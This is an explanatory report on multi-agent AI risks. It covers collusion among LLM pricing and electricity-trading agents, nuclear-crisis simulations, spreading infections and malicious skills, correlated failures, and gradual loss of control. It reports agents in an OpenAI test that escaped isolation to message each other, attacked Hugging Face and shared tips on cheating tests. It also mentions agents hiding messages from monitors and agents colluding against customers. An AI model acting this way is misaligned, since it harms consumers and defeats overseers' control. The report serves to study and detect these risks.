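The five sellers never settled on a price within 1,000 rounds. Keppo and colleagues take this as support for the classical view that collusion gets harder as sellers are added. That seems right about stability, but their percentages understate the overcharge in larger markets because they measure every price against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added. With the same demand formula and settings, it is about 1.33 for four sellers and 1.31 for five. The four sellers therefore charged about 23 percent above the competitive price, and the five about 15 percent above it.

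Mixing different models does not reliably reduce collusion either. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets of four sellers using the cheapest models from four providers, with 20 runs of 200 rounds for each combination. He measured the share of a monopoly's extra profit that the sellers captured. Four copies of Claude captured 79 percent, four of Gemini 72 percent and four of DeepSeek 24 percent. Four copies of GPT captured none, but their customers did not benefit, because prices usually drifted above even the monopoly level. Two Geminis and two Claudes captured 92 percent, more than four copies of either model. One of each model captured only 2 percent. On average across all combinations, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones.

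Lee also found that Gemini pulled the price up, but DeepSeek and Claude took more of the profit. Gemini started and settled at the highest price, while the other two priced a few cents below it. An investigator who looked only for the most profitable seller would miss the one that pulled the price up.

How a company connects the model to the market also matters. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market for identical goods in which the cheapest seller wins every customer. Agents that read the full history of their rival's prices and set a price every round could keep prices high. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits, and updated a range of possible prices only every 25 rounds, moved towards competition when they faced copies of themselves. An auditor who read only the prompt and the model's name could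 easily miss this difference.

Telling agents not to collude has had mixed results, so it would be unwise to rely on that instruction alone. When Keppo and colleagues gave it to two patient agents running on GPT-5-mini, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. They ran each version only five times, and they point out that companies may have little reason to add the instruction and regulators may be unable to check it. According to Lee's summary, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of market, where sellers chose quantities, and found that a written prohibition did not reduce collusion but enforcement from outside the agents did.

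The best evidence from a real market predates language-model agents. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This would be expected if the programs had learned to avoid undercutting each other, and is hard to explain if the software only helped each station judge demand. But stations choose when to adopt software, so other changes at the same time could explain part of the rise. Language-model pricing is too new to have produced comparable data.

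### Testing the electricity traders for collusion

Generators can raise electricity prices by withholding power. *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (2025) distinguishes physical withholding, where a company holds back some of its capacity, from economic withholding, where it asks a price so high that nobody buys. One large company can withhold power alone, and withholding is notoriously hard to prove.

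Suppose the region needs 1,000 megawatts for an hour, and each of the twenty companies can supply 55, or 1,100 in all. Generation costs $40 per megawatt-hour. If the companies compete, the price is $60, each sells 50 megawatt-hours on average, and each earns $1,000. If each holds back 5 megawatts, the region needs all the remaining supply, the price rises to $90, and each company earns $2,500. A company that offered all 55 megawatts at just under $90 while the others held back would earn about $2,750.

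The threshold for patience is (2,750 − 2,500) ÷ (2,750 − 1,000), or about 0.14. This is far below the 0.95 for twenty sellers when one could take the whole market, because a company already running near full output has little more to sell. In this example, the number of companies gives much less protection than it appears to, and that protection is weakest when supply is tight, which is also when withholding power is most likely to cause a blackout.

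Learning programs can find such strategies. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, simulated four generators on a small network with limited transmission lines. Each generator's program saw its own sales and profit and the prices across the network, but not its rivals' offers. In some cases, the programs kept profits above the competitive level in ways that suggested collusion, although nobody had told them to collude. In other cases, profits were high without clear signs of collusion. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou adapted their network from one designed to allow strong collusion, so the experiment shows that collusion is possible but doesn't measure how common it would be.

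Their method may be more useful to a regulator than the result. High profits alone prove little, since they can come from scarcity or a shared error, so Seredyński and Tsaousoglou look for three other signs:

- **Punishment.** They force one program to compete hard and see whether the rest cut their offers for a while, then return to high prices.
- **Dependence on the future.** They train the programs again with little memory and little weight on later profits. If collusion was keeping prices up, prices should fall.
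- **Temptation refused.** They check whether a program could have gained by undercutting, and whether its profits would have dropped below their original level once the others responded.

The market operator could run similar tests on copies of the twenty agents, if the companies had to provide them. Forcing one agent to compete would be especially informative about the fifteen that share a model. If those agents were holding back power because of the same bad forecast, they would have no particular reason to punish a company that sold more.

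Reading the agents' notes might also help. In Lee's experiment, the Gemini and Claude agents used a form of the word "collude" in more than a fifth of their notes. The GPT agents almost never did, even while their prices drifted upwards. A search for incriminating words would catch some agents and miss others, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its price. Reid and colleagues also warn of agents that hide messages to each other in ordinary text to evade monitoring. The pricing experiments suggest that agents may be able to collude without sending messages, so blocking messages would not be enough.

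### Why a bargain that both sides prefer can fail

Private information and the inability to make a credible commitment are two common obstacles to deals that would benefit both principals. The political scientist James Fearon made them central to his 1995 explanation of why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off.

Suppose two of the electricity companies, A and B, own a battery together and dispute who should receive the $100,000 it earned. Arbitration would cost each company $10,000. If A has a 60 percent chance of winning, A would end up with $50,000 on average after paying for arbitration, and B with $30,000. Any settlement that gives A between $50,000 and $70,000 would leave both better off than arbitration.

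Now suppose A's chance of winning is either 80 percent or 40 percent, depending on documents that only A has read, and B thinks the two equally likely. If B's agent offers $70,000, A will accept in either case and B will keep $30,000. If it offers $30,000, the result depends on A's case. If the case is weak, A accepts and B keeps $70,000. If it is strong, A refuses and B gets $10,000 on average from arbitration. The low offer is therefore worth $40,000 to B on average, $10,000 more than the high offer, so an agent that serves B faithfully makes it. Half the time, A refuses and the companies waste $20,000 between them on arbitration. A's agent cannot prevent this by saying that A's case is strong, because it would have the same reason to say so if the case were weak. It could, however, show the documents to B or to an auditor both trust.

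Even if neither side has secrets, a bargain can fail if one side will later have the power to break it. For example, two states might both want a border region worth 100 a year for the next two years. A war this year would cost each state 10 and settle who holds the region for both years. State A would have a 60 percent chance of winning, so war is worth 110 to A (60 percent of 200, minus 10) and 70 to B. Both would prefer to split the income 60–40 each year, which gives A 120 and B 80.

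But B is rearming, and next year A's chance of winning will fall to 10 percent. War will then be worth nothing to A (10 percent of 100, minus 10), so B could take the whole region without a fight. Even if B gave up the entire 100 this year, A would do better to attack now. A promise from B to keep sharing would solve the problem only if something could hold B to it. The electricity companies can use contracts and courts to enforce such promises, but states often have nothing as reliable.

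AI agents could ease these obstacles or add to them. Two agents might let a neutral program inspect confidential documents and report only whether a claim is true. But a principal can replace its agent overnight, so a promise that depends on the current agent's behavior is worth little unless it also binds the principal.

### Simulated crises between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice in advance. The options ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war.

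Payne used accidents to create private information in the game. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of turning into something more extreme than the model had chosen. Only that model was told about the accident, so to its opponent the escalation looked deliberate. Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games, and some models reasoned about how to exploit the opponent's false impression.

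The announcements were weak commitments because they did not bind the models. The strategist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat or promise is more credible when the side making it limits its own future options, and the game gave the models no way to do this. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced in roughly three-quarters of turns, and Gemini in only half. Claude was reliable when little was at stake, but when more was at stake it usually went further than it had said it would.

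At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games. Models reached full-scale nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice GPT-5.2 chose extreme actions that accidents then escalated to full-scale war. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something in any game.

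GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It was mostly restrained in open-ended games against the other two models and lost all of them, but it won 75 percent of its games with a deadline. Its median peak level of escalation rose from 175 to 900, on a scale that ends at 1,000. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain all of the change. A tester who saw only the open-ended games would still have badly misjudged the model.

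Earlier research had similar findings. According to Payne, Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several language models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was worded.

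None of this shows how often real commanders, with or without AI advice, would use nuclear weapons. Payne's rules reward escalation, because each turn territory moves towards the side that took the more extreme action, and a side that gains enough territory wins. The absence of concessions is therefore less surprising than it first seems. The models also played assigned roles, including a leader with a high tolerance for risk, and in some scenarios the player was told that its opportunity might not come again. No humans played the same states under the same rules, so there is no human result to compare with the 95 percent figure. Real leaders can also telephone each other, consult advisers, delay, and fear for their own families.

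The games are better evidence about the models than about war. They show that models that seem cautious in one setting can escalate sharply in another, and that making threats believable does not necessarily calm a crisis. Two copies of Claude rated each other's threats as highly credible and still used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but he expects them to have more influence on choosing targets, judging an opponent's intentions and communicating in a crisis, where bad advice could do great damage.

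### Using up a shared resource

Shared resources create a related problem, because each user gains from taking a little more, while all users share the loss. Suppose the twenty electricity companies draw water for their turbines from one reservoir that holds 100 units. The water left each evening doubles overnight, up to 100 units. Together the companies can take 50 units a day, or 2.5 each, indefinitely.

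If each company instead takes 3 units, half a unit more than the share that would let the supply last indefinitely, they use 60 units on the first day. The remaining 40 double to 80 overnight. They use another 60 on the second day, and the remaining 20 double to 40. On the third day the companies try to take 60 units, but only 40 are left, so they empty the reservoir and it cannot refill.

Each company still has a reason to take the extra half unit, because it gets all of that water today. Leaving it in the reservoir would add one unit the next day, but the twenty companies would share that unit, so each would get only 0.05. Retaliation would not help, because a company that punishes a greedy neighbour by taking more water empties the reservoir faster.

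In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, language-model agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and could talk to each other between rounds. All but the most capable models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Communication was important to the successes. Many agents failed because they did not work out what would happen to the whole group if everyone acted as they did.

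That last problem is one of reasoning, and models now reason much better than they did in 2024, so GovSim's scores are a poor guide to how today's agents would manage a reservoir. But better reasoning would not remove the incentive to take the extra half unit. An agent could calculate exactly when the water will run out and still serve its principal best by taking more before the others do.

To find overuse early, somebody has to measure the resource itself. The operator of the reservoir would compare the amount of water taken with the amount that returns, and check whether the agents take less as the level falls. If they take more to get their share before it runs out, the operator cannot rely on a shortage to reduce their use. A limit on each company's use would help, if companies could not get round it by running several agents under different names.

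### Whether more capable agents cooperate better

More capable agents seem better at finding ways to cooperate, but their cooperation does not always benefit everyone else. In GovSim, only the strongest models of 2024 preserved the shared resource, and only sometimes. In the pricing experiments, cooperation hurts customers, and it has continued with better models. Fish and her co-authors still found high prices with GPT-5.2, two years after their first experiment. Keppo and colleagues found that a pair of patient GPT-5-mini agents raised prices by 57 percent, compared with 22 percent for the smaller DeepSeek model. The models in Payne's games predicted each other's moves fairly well much of the time, yet none offered a concession.

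These comparisons are rough, because the models differ in training as well as ability. When Keppo and colleagues matched a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) against one with 14 billion, the size difference hardly affected the price. The larger model set a high price early, and the smaller one learned to follow it. The pattern so far fits Hammond and colleagues' expectation that greater capability could make conflict and collusion worse. It gives no reason to expect that more capable agents will look after people they haven't been asked to consider.

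### Which of these failures could become catastrophic

Most of these failures cost money. If the electricity traders collude, households pay too much until someone notices, and a regulator might later order refunds. If two companies waste $20,000 on arbitration, their shareholders lose a little. A useful test is whether the harm would stop if people switched the agents off. Electricity prices would soon fall once the electricity companies went back to competing, but households that had gone without heating would still have suffered.

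Collusion becomes more dangerous when the sellers withhold something essential. Agents that each hold back 5 megawatts of electricity to raise the price may have no information that a power station is about to fail. The lost and withheld power could together cause a blackout, though this would not be a catastrophe unless it spread far beyond the region.

Armed conflict is the clearest route to mass death. The danger depends more on what a model can do in the real world than on how aggressive it is in a game. A model that summarises newspaper reports for a general has little direct power, but one that recommends targets during an attack could influence an irreversible decision, since switching the model off would not recall a missile. The time available to check the model's advice matters as much as its formal authority, because an officer with two minutes to decide may have to accept what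 it recommends.

Overuse could also have permanent effects if the resource recovers slowly and people cannot live without it. Unlike agents that book too many restaurant tables, agents that helped thousands of farms pump from the same aquifer could do lasting damage by lowering it for generations. Each farmer might see only good harvests until the wells ran dry.

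## Checking for failures that spread or combine

Agents can also cause harm together even when their goals do not conflict. One agent can pass a fault to the next, many agents can fail at the same time because they share a model or a rule, and several agents may be able to do together what none could do alone.

### When a failure dies out and when it grows

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. For AI agents, R is the number of other agents a faulty agent contacts, multiplied by the chance that each contact passes on the fault.

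Suppose one electricity company's agent accepts a false report that a transmission line has closed, and repeats it to twenty agents at other companies, suppliers and customers. If each has a 4 percent chance of accepting the report and repeating it to twenty more, each agent that spreads the report recruits 0.8 others on average (R = 20 × 0.04 = 0.8). The rounds of repetition tend to shrink, and the outbreak reaches an average of five agents, including the first (1 ÷ (1 − 0.8)). If the chance is 8 percent, R is 1.6 and the outbreak tends to grow. The tenth round would average 110 agents, if that many remained to mislead. But about a third of these outbreaks would still die out by luck, so a few incidents that died out are weak evidence that the next one will.

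Slow correction can have the same effect as low resistance. If the agent makes twenty contacts a day, each with a 4 percent chance of spreading the failure, and its company corrects it after one day, R is 0.8. If the company takes two days, the agent makes forty contacts and R is 1.6.

Spread also depends on how many agents the channel lets each message reach. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) points out that making agents ten times harder to infect does not reduce spread if each message also reaches ten times as many agents. On a forum where every agent reads every post, even the most resistant model it tested would pass the threshold once the forum had more than ten agents.

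An outbreak also slows as it runs out of new agents to infect. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured this among agents that read each other's files, where R eventually fell below 1. The paper suggests screening the most widely read agents' files first, because this could prevent a disproportionate share of the spread.

### How errors and instructions spread in experiments

Ordinary mistakes can spread without an attacker. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tested this by giving the first agent in a team a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. In five of the six software frameworks tested, every agent in the team eventually adopted the error, even in some teams with agents assigned to review the work. One possible reason is conformity bias, which *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes as agents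 reinforcing each other's errors instead of checking them independently. However, the notice was part of the first agent's own instructions, so it started with more authority than a stranger's message would have.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied messages that persuade an agent to adopt an idea and pass it on. They introduced agents in pairs, wiped their working memory after each meeting, and followed the message from one agent to the next. Agents that had copied the message into their standing instructions infected the next agent 55 percent of the time, so the number of infected agents would grow if each had two meetings. Agents that had saved it elsewhere infected the next agent 17 percent of the time and would need six meetings each for the number to grow.

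Results varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost totally immune. Messages designed to spread by persuasion alone also failed in a simulated social network. On the real Moltbook, Papadopoulos and colleagues found attempts, but none that spread very successfully. They consider the risk real but currently limited.

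*AgentWorm* (2026) reports a more alarming result. It assumes that each agent has five contacts per cycle and that people clean up 5 percent of infections in that time. Its version of R, which accounts for the clean-up, is between 21 and 32. By the same formula, R would still be about 1.6 to 2.4 if people cleaned up half of all infections per cycle. The two results are compatible, because *AgentWorm* holds the chance of transmission fixed during each outbreak, while Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a warning or a less trusted channel can greatly reduce it.

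An agent that seldom starts harmful work may still continue what another agent has started. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested four agent set-ups on twenty scenarios. The agents took harmful actions in 0 to 5 percent of normal tasks, but in 40 to 95 percent of cases where they took over another agent's half-finished harmful work. They were also more likely to continue such work than to obey a direct request to do the same harm.

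A company that tests its agent only on fresh tasks would miss this weakness. But the experiment used only twenty scenarios, so 5 percent is a single case, and the harmful work came from a model the researchers had deliberately modified. The experiment also covers only one step of transmission. Wu and colleagues state that it does not demonstrate a cascade, a failure that spreads from one system to others faster than people contain it.

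### Spread outside the laboratory

Attackers have already reached users through shared tool registries. These are public catalogues of "skills", packages of instructions and code that equip an agent for a particular task. In early 2026, attackers uploaded skills that stole passwords and digital keys to ClawHub, the main registry for the agent software OpenClaw. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports at least 1,184 malicious skills from twelve accounts. Anyone whose account was more than a week old could publish. According to *ASTELD* (2026), about 12 percent of the 2,857 skills examined in the first audit were malicious.

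Scanning has only partly helped. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 malicious skills among about 150,000 in seven registries, some of which advertise security checks. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes an analysis of 67,453 ClawHub submissions with three scanning tools. For more than 80 percent of the skills flagged as malicious, only one tool raised any alarm, so a registry that relies on one scanner could miss many of them.

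A single copy of a malicious skill in a registry can reach everyone who downloads it, without passing from agent to agent. The number of downloads therefore matters more than R. The audits show that malicious skills can reach users this way, but they did not count victims, so the amount of harm is unknown from them.

Agents have also drawn each other into harmful projects without an outside attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skills that included many impossible tasks. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to share messages. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Of 533 agents active on the message board around the time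 of the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in.

That 90 percent figure does not estimate the chance of transmission between agents in general, because most agents that reached the board were already looking for ways to cheat. About 95 percent of the agents involved also ran on one unreleased model. The investigators had only six days and relied heavily on AI systems to analyse the records. Still, the incident is a warning about singular governance: OpenAI had authority over every agent, yet the board was still in use five days after it started.

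In a separate episode, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on a public wiki, according to Wu and colleagues. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents shared tips on cheating in tests and that OpenAI described the episode as misalignment. Volunteers then found more sites that agents had used in this way, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

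None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. To cause one, a failure would have to reach agents that control essential equipment, spread faster than people could disconnect them, and do damage that lasted after the clean-up. The electricity companies' agents can only buy and sell, so a false report that reached all twenty would disrupt one market until the operator suspended trading. The danger would be much greater if they could also switch power stations on and off.

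### When many agents fail at once

A shared fault can affect many agents without spreading from one to another. Suppose each of the fifteen electricity agents that share a model misjudges the evening's prices on 5 percent of days. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all fifteen are wrong on the same day is 0.05¹⁵, or about 3 in 10²⁰. If every mistake comes from one fault in the shared model, the chance is 5 percent, or about eighteen days a year.

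Real cases will usually fall between these extremes, but even a rare shared fault largely determines the chance that all fifteen fail together. If the shared fault occurs on 1 percent of days and all other mistakes are independent, that chance is still about 1 percent on any given day.

In the earlier example, the twenty companies could supply 1,100 megawatts and the region needed 1,000. If each mistaken agent holds back 7 megawatts, fourteen mistakes leave 2 megawatts to spare, but a fifteenth leaves the region 5 megawatts short. Such a shortage could happen once in the life of the universe or every few weeks, depending almost entirely on how correlated the agents' mistakes are.

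Using different models does not make their mistakes independent. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. For each model, they removed the part of its trading that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then measured how similar the remainder was across models. The remainder was more alike in pairs of more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging over many models would still leave about half of one model's variance. The seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the link between capability and similarity is less certain than the statistical tests suggest.

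Similar behavior can be useful when the shared information is accurate. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, replacing random traders with language models brought prices closer to true value. But when no random traders remained and every agent read the same false commentary, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as in a market of only random traders.

### A model of AI wealth managers

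In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated AI agents that manage people's savings. Each agent forms a view of the market, chooses investments, runs an automatic risk check and trades. The agents trade shares in twenty large American companies. Price movements are drawn from 1990 to 2022, and heavy selling by the agents pushes prices down further. Half the agents reduce their holdings when prices become volatile, and 30 percent halve their holdings after a client has lost 15 percent.

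Kohli first asks how many independent investors the agents amount to. If N agents' views have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

This equals N with no correlation and 1 with perfect correlation, and it approaches 1/ρ when N is very large. Kohli estimates a correlation of about 0.5, based partly on figures in which one provider had 80.5 percent of chatbot use. Millions of clients' agents would then provide about as much variety of opinion as two independent investors. Dividing the clients equally among very many providers would raise the equivalent number of independent investors only to 3.5.

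This lack of variety did not cause the worst market-wide sell-offs. Kohli measured how far the agents pushed prices down over five days. When agents managed 5 percent of the market, the drop exceeded 1.41 percent only 1 percent of the time. The table shows how different measures changed that 1.41 percent figure.

| Measure | Change in the severity of sell-offs |
|---|---|
| Dividing clients among ten equal providers | No measurable change |
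| Adding strong random variation to agents' views | 12% worse |
| Spreading each trade over five days | 24% better |
| Limiting agents' trading on days of heavy selling | 35% better |
| Giving agents different settings for their risk rules | 52% better |
| Slower trades, a trading limit and varied settings together | 63% better |

Mixing providers failed because an agent's view mostly moves money between shares. The whole market falls when the automatic rules make many agents sell everything at once, whatever their views. The combined measures had no measurable cost to clients.

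The crash of October 1987 is a precedent. Investors had placed $60 billion to $90 billion of shares under formulas that sold as prices fell, and the formulas sold into the crash. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10 percent of the market, the fall was 8.6 percentage points deeper. The combined measures reduced the extra fall to about 2.5 points, although this estimate is very uncertain. In replays of the slower declines of 2008 and 2022, the market did not end any lower, because the agents sold early and began buying again before the bottom.

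Kohli's agents follow fixed rules rather than running on language models, and nobody yet has large-scale data on how real agents of this kind trade. Other investors might limit a fall in prices by buying what the agents sell, or worsen it by selling first. The finding that automatic rules matter more than variety of models therefore justifies examining the rules, but does not reliably predict the size of a crash.

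### Testing the electricity traders for shared faults

With Kohli's settings, the formula gives the twenty electricity traders a score equivalent to about two independent decision-makers. If all twenty used different models, the score would be about three. The settings come from finance, so these numbers only illustrate how little variety there may be among twenty companies.

Kohli's result on mixing providers does not apply to the six o'clock shortage. An investor's agent that avoids one stock buys another, but nothing replaces power held back at six. Kohli's test of a single faulty provider is a better comparison, because the damage there did depend on the provider's share of the agents. A provider with 80 percent of the agents caused a peak fall of 1.05 percent, compared with 0.19 percent for one with 10 percent. If no model ran more than five of the electricity traders, a fault in one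 model would remove 35 megawatts, and the region would still have 65 megawatts to spare.

Giving the agents different rules would also help. Even twenty different models could act together if every company told its agent to hold back power whenever the forecast price for eight o'clock was 20 percent higher than the price at six. Spreading trades over several days would not work, because the supply of electricity has to match demand at every moment.

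To test for shared faults, the market operator could run copies of all twenty agents on the same past evenings, with false forecasts added to some. Every agent ought to save power when a worse shortage is coming, so the operator should then remove the part of each agent's response that real conditions justify, as Ross and colleagues did, and treat the rest as error. If the errors still coincide after the operator swaps the models, the cause is probably the forecast or a common rule.

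A shared fault in one region would cause a few hours of expensive disruption. To cause lasting collapse, it would have to hit many regions at once and disable their backup systems.

### What agents can do only in combination

Suppose a dangerous task has three steps, and each of three agents can do a different step nine times in ten but can't do the other two at all. An evaluator who tests each agent alone on the whole task will see it fail every time, but the three agents working together will succeed about 73 percent of the time (0.9³).

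Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed this with real models in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). They split harmful tasks so that a capable, aligned model did the difficult but harmless parts, and a weaker, less aligned model did the rest. The combination produced harmful results, such as insecure computer code, much more often than either model alone. The capable model did nothing that its safety rules prohibited, so aligning it better would not have prevented the harm.

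In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do. They argue that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each lack this general ability. For example, one agent could plan a financial report, a second find the company's filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse them. A patchwork could form gradually as agents join, or suddenly when someone introduces a better system for dividing up work. It could hire people for the few tasks it could not do.

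If a group of AI agents gained abilities that its members lack, people might not notice at first, because there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, across many kinds of work, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

Their case rests on argument rather than experiment, and handovers are a serious obstacle. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, a twenty-step task succeeds only 12 percent of the time unless the agents catch and repair mistakes. But agents can easily check their work and retry, so the problem may shrink as they improve.

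### Group behaviour that nobody designed

Groups of agents can also develop habits that no member had. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired up agents from groups of 24 to 200. Each agent in a pair picked a name from a list, and both gained points if their picks matched. The agents remembered only their own recent meetings, yet whole groups settled on one name. Some groups consistently favoured a particular name even though their members had no preference when tested alone. A small minority that stuck to a different name could convert the rest once it reached a certain size.

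In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of agents guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and received very little feedback. They coordinated poorly with basic instructions. When Riedl changed the instructions to give each agent a personality and tell it to think about what the others might do, the agents began to play complementary roles and act more like a team.

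Both experiments used simple games, so they show that group behaviour can differ from individual behaviour but not that it will be dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face is more worrying because the agents had real tools. One agent coordinated hundreds of others, and some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to help the rest. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a long time. However, most of the agents were copies of the same model, so their advantage came from numbers and shared information rather than the complementary skills that Tomašev and colleagues describe.

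To cause a catastrophe, such a group would need every ability the task required, including a way to act in the physical world, and would have to keep running after people tried to stop it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on computing time from one company, and their activity dropped sharply after many of their runs ended. If hundreds of owners had each supplied a few of the agents, no single company could have shut down the whole group.

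## Checking for gradual loss of human control through competition

People could also lose control gradually through competition, as companies make thousands of ordinary business decisions, each sensible for the company that makes it. Somebody can investigate a blackout or an attack, but in this case nobody would have attacked, colluded or made an obvious mistake, so there might be no moment when anyone raised the alarm.

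### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story in six main steps about how this could end in human extinction.

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Rival technology companies use it to build software that recommends more profitable business decisions.
2. Managers let the software run their staff directly. Companies that automate less fall behind, so nearly every industry follows.
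3. Mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade with each other and with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Within a few years, most of their human workers have left with generous retirement packages.
4. Each company pursues something like maximum production, though its exact objectives lie hidden in trained software. People enjoy cheap goods in abundance. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a useful paper trail.
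5. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Because goods are cheap and plentiful, it is hard to convince a court that anyone has suffered harm.
6. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives threaten them, everyone depends on the companies, which are too well defended to stop. They gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

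Critch then gives two more versions that end the same way. In the second, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In the third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand regular reports, but countries with looser rules grow faster and the stricter countries relax theirs.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one whose outcome hardly depends on which agents carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. In the production web, competition keeps the process on course by rewarding whoever produces faster.

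This affects the choice of remedy. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to skip the restaurant than to persuade one member to stay behind. Similarly, shutting down or realigning one company might achieve little if a competitor takes its place, but a rule that eased competitive pressure on all the companies could work. Critch recommends both kinds of remedy.

The three versions illustrate the idea but are not evidence for it, because Critch wrote the same ending for all three. The argument depends on whether real competition would leave owners unable to correct their companies.

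### Why boards might stop checking

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked why an automated chief executive that served its board would not simply explain the danger to the directors. In Critch's answer, the executive does meet the board regularly at first, and the directors correct it. Then they notice that these meetings slow the company down, and tell the executive to act without meeting first. It warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards fail to reach an agreement.

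This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the transmission line example, with careful supervision as the restrained choice. Suppose the electricity market runs a round every five minutes and one company's staff take twelve minutes to approve each offer. The company misses at least two rounds each time, so its directors switch to approving a daily plan. A rival switches to a weekly plan so that it can react faster to surprises, and soon all twenty companies approve little more than an annual budget. If the market operator required a daily review from everyone, no company would fall behind its rivals by doing one.

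### Whether the companies are simply misaligned

Christiano disputed that these executives were aligned. To him, a central example of misalignment is an executive that keeps its board content with each decision while drifting further from what the board really wants. He also asked how the shareholders would come to lose everything, since a company that served them well would automate just as fully and trade just as fast, then use the proceeds as they wished.

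Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that it is unsafe to treat a number close to 1 as if it were 1. One to the millionth power is still 1, but 0.9999 to the millionth power is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

As a risk calculation, this is the chance that a million systems all behave well if each has a 99.99 percent chance of doing so. It implies disaster only if failures are independent and a single one is enough to cause it. On average, about 100 of the million systems would fail. If a catastrophe required at least 200 independent failures, its chance would be less than 1 in 10¹⁶. If every failure came from one shared fault, as it might with the fifteen electricity agents, there would be a 1 in 10,000 chance that all million systems failed together.

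The calculation fits Critch's story better as a description of gradual erosion. Suppose a company repeatedly hands its work to newer systems, and each preserves 99.99 percent of the previous one's alignment with the owners. About 37 percent of the original alignment would remain after 10,000 handovers, and almost none after a million. But if the board restored full alignment after every 100 handovers, alignment would never fall below 99 percent. Small imperfections are therefore dangerous mainly when nobody corrects them, so it matters a great deal whether boards keep checking.

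Another participant in the discussion suggested that which side is right depends on how hard the checks are. If a small team could check an AI executive in a couple of days, it makes sense to call the system slightly misaligned and blame competition for the rest. But if a check took a large part of the effort spent training the system, the technical problem was never solved.

That seems right, and it makes the dispute more about where to put effort than about the word "aligned". Christiano would make alignment more reliable and reduce what boards must sacrifice to choose it. Critch would work on ways for companies and countries to agree not to give up alignment. As others pointed out, an aligned executive might help by proposing such an agreement to its rivals, but its directors would have to be willing to listen and its rivals would have to keep their word.

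### How much caring about people would cost

Christiano also argues that companies and countries that look after people would lose very little by doing so. He imagines an economy that saves 99 percent of its income on average, while one party saves 95 percent and spends the rest. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he says, that party's share has fallen by about half.

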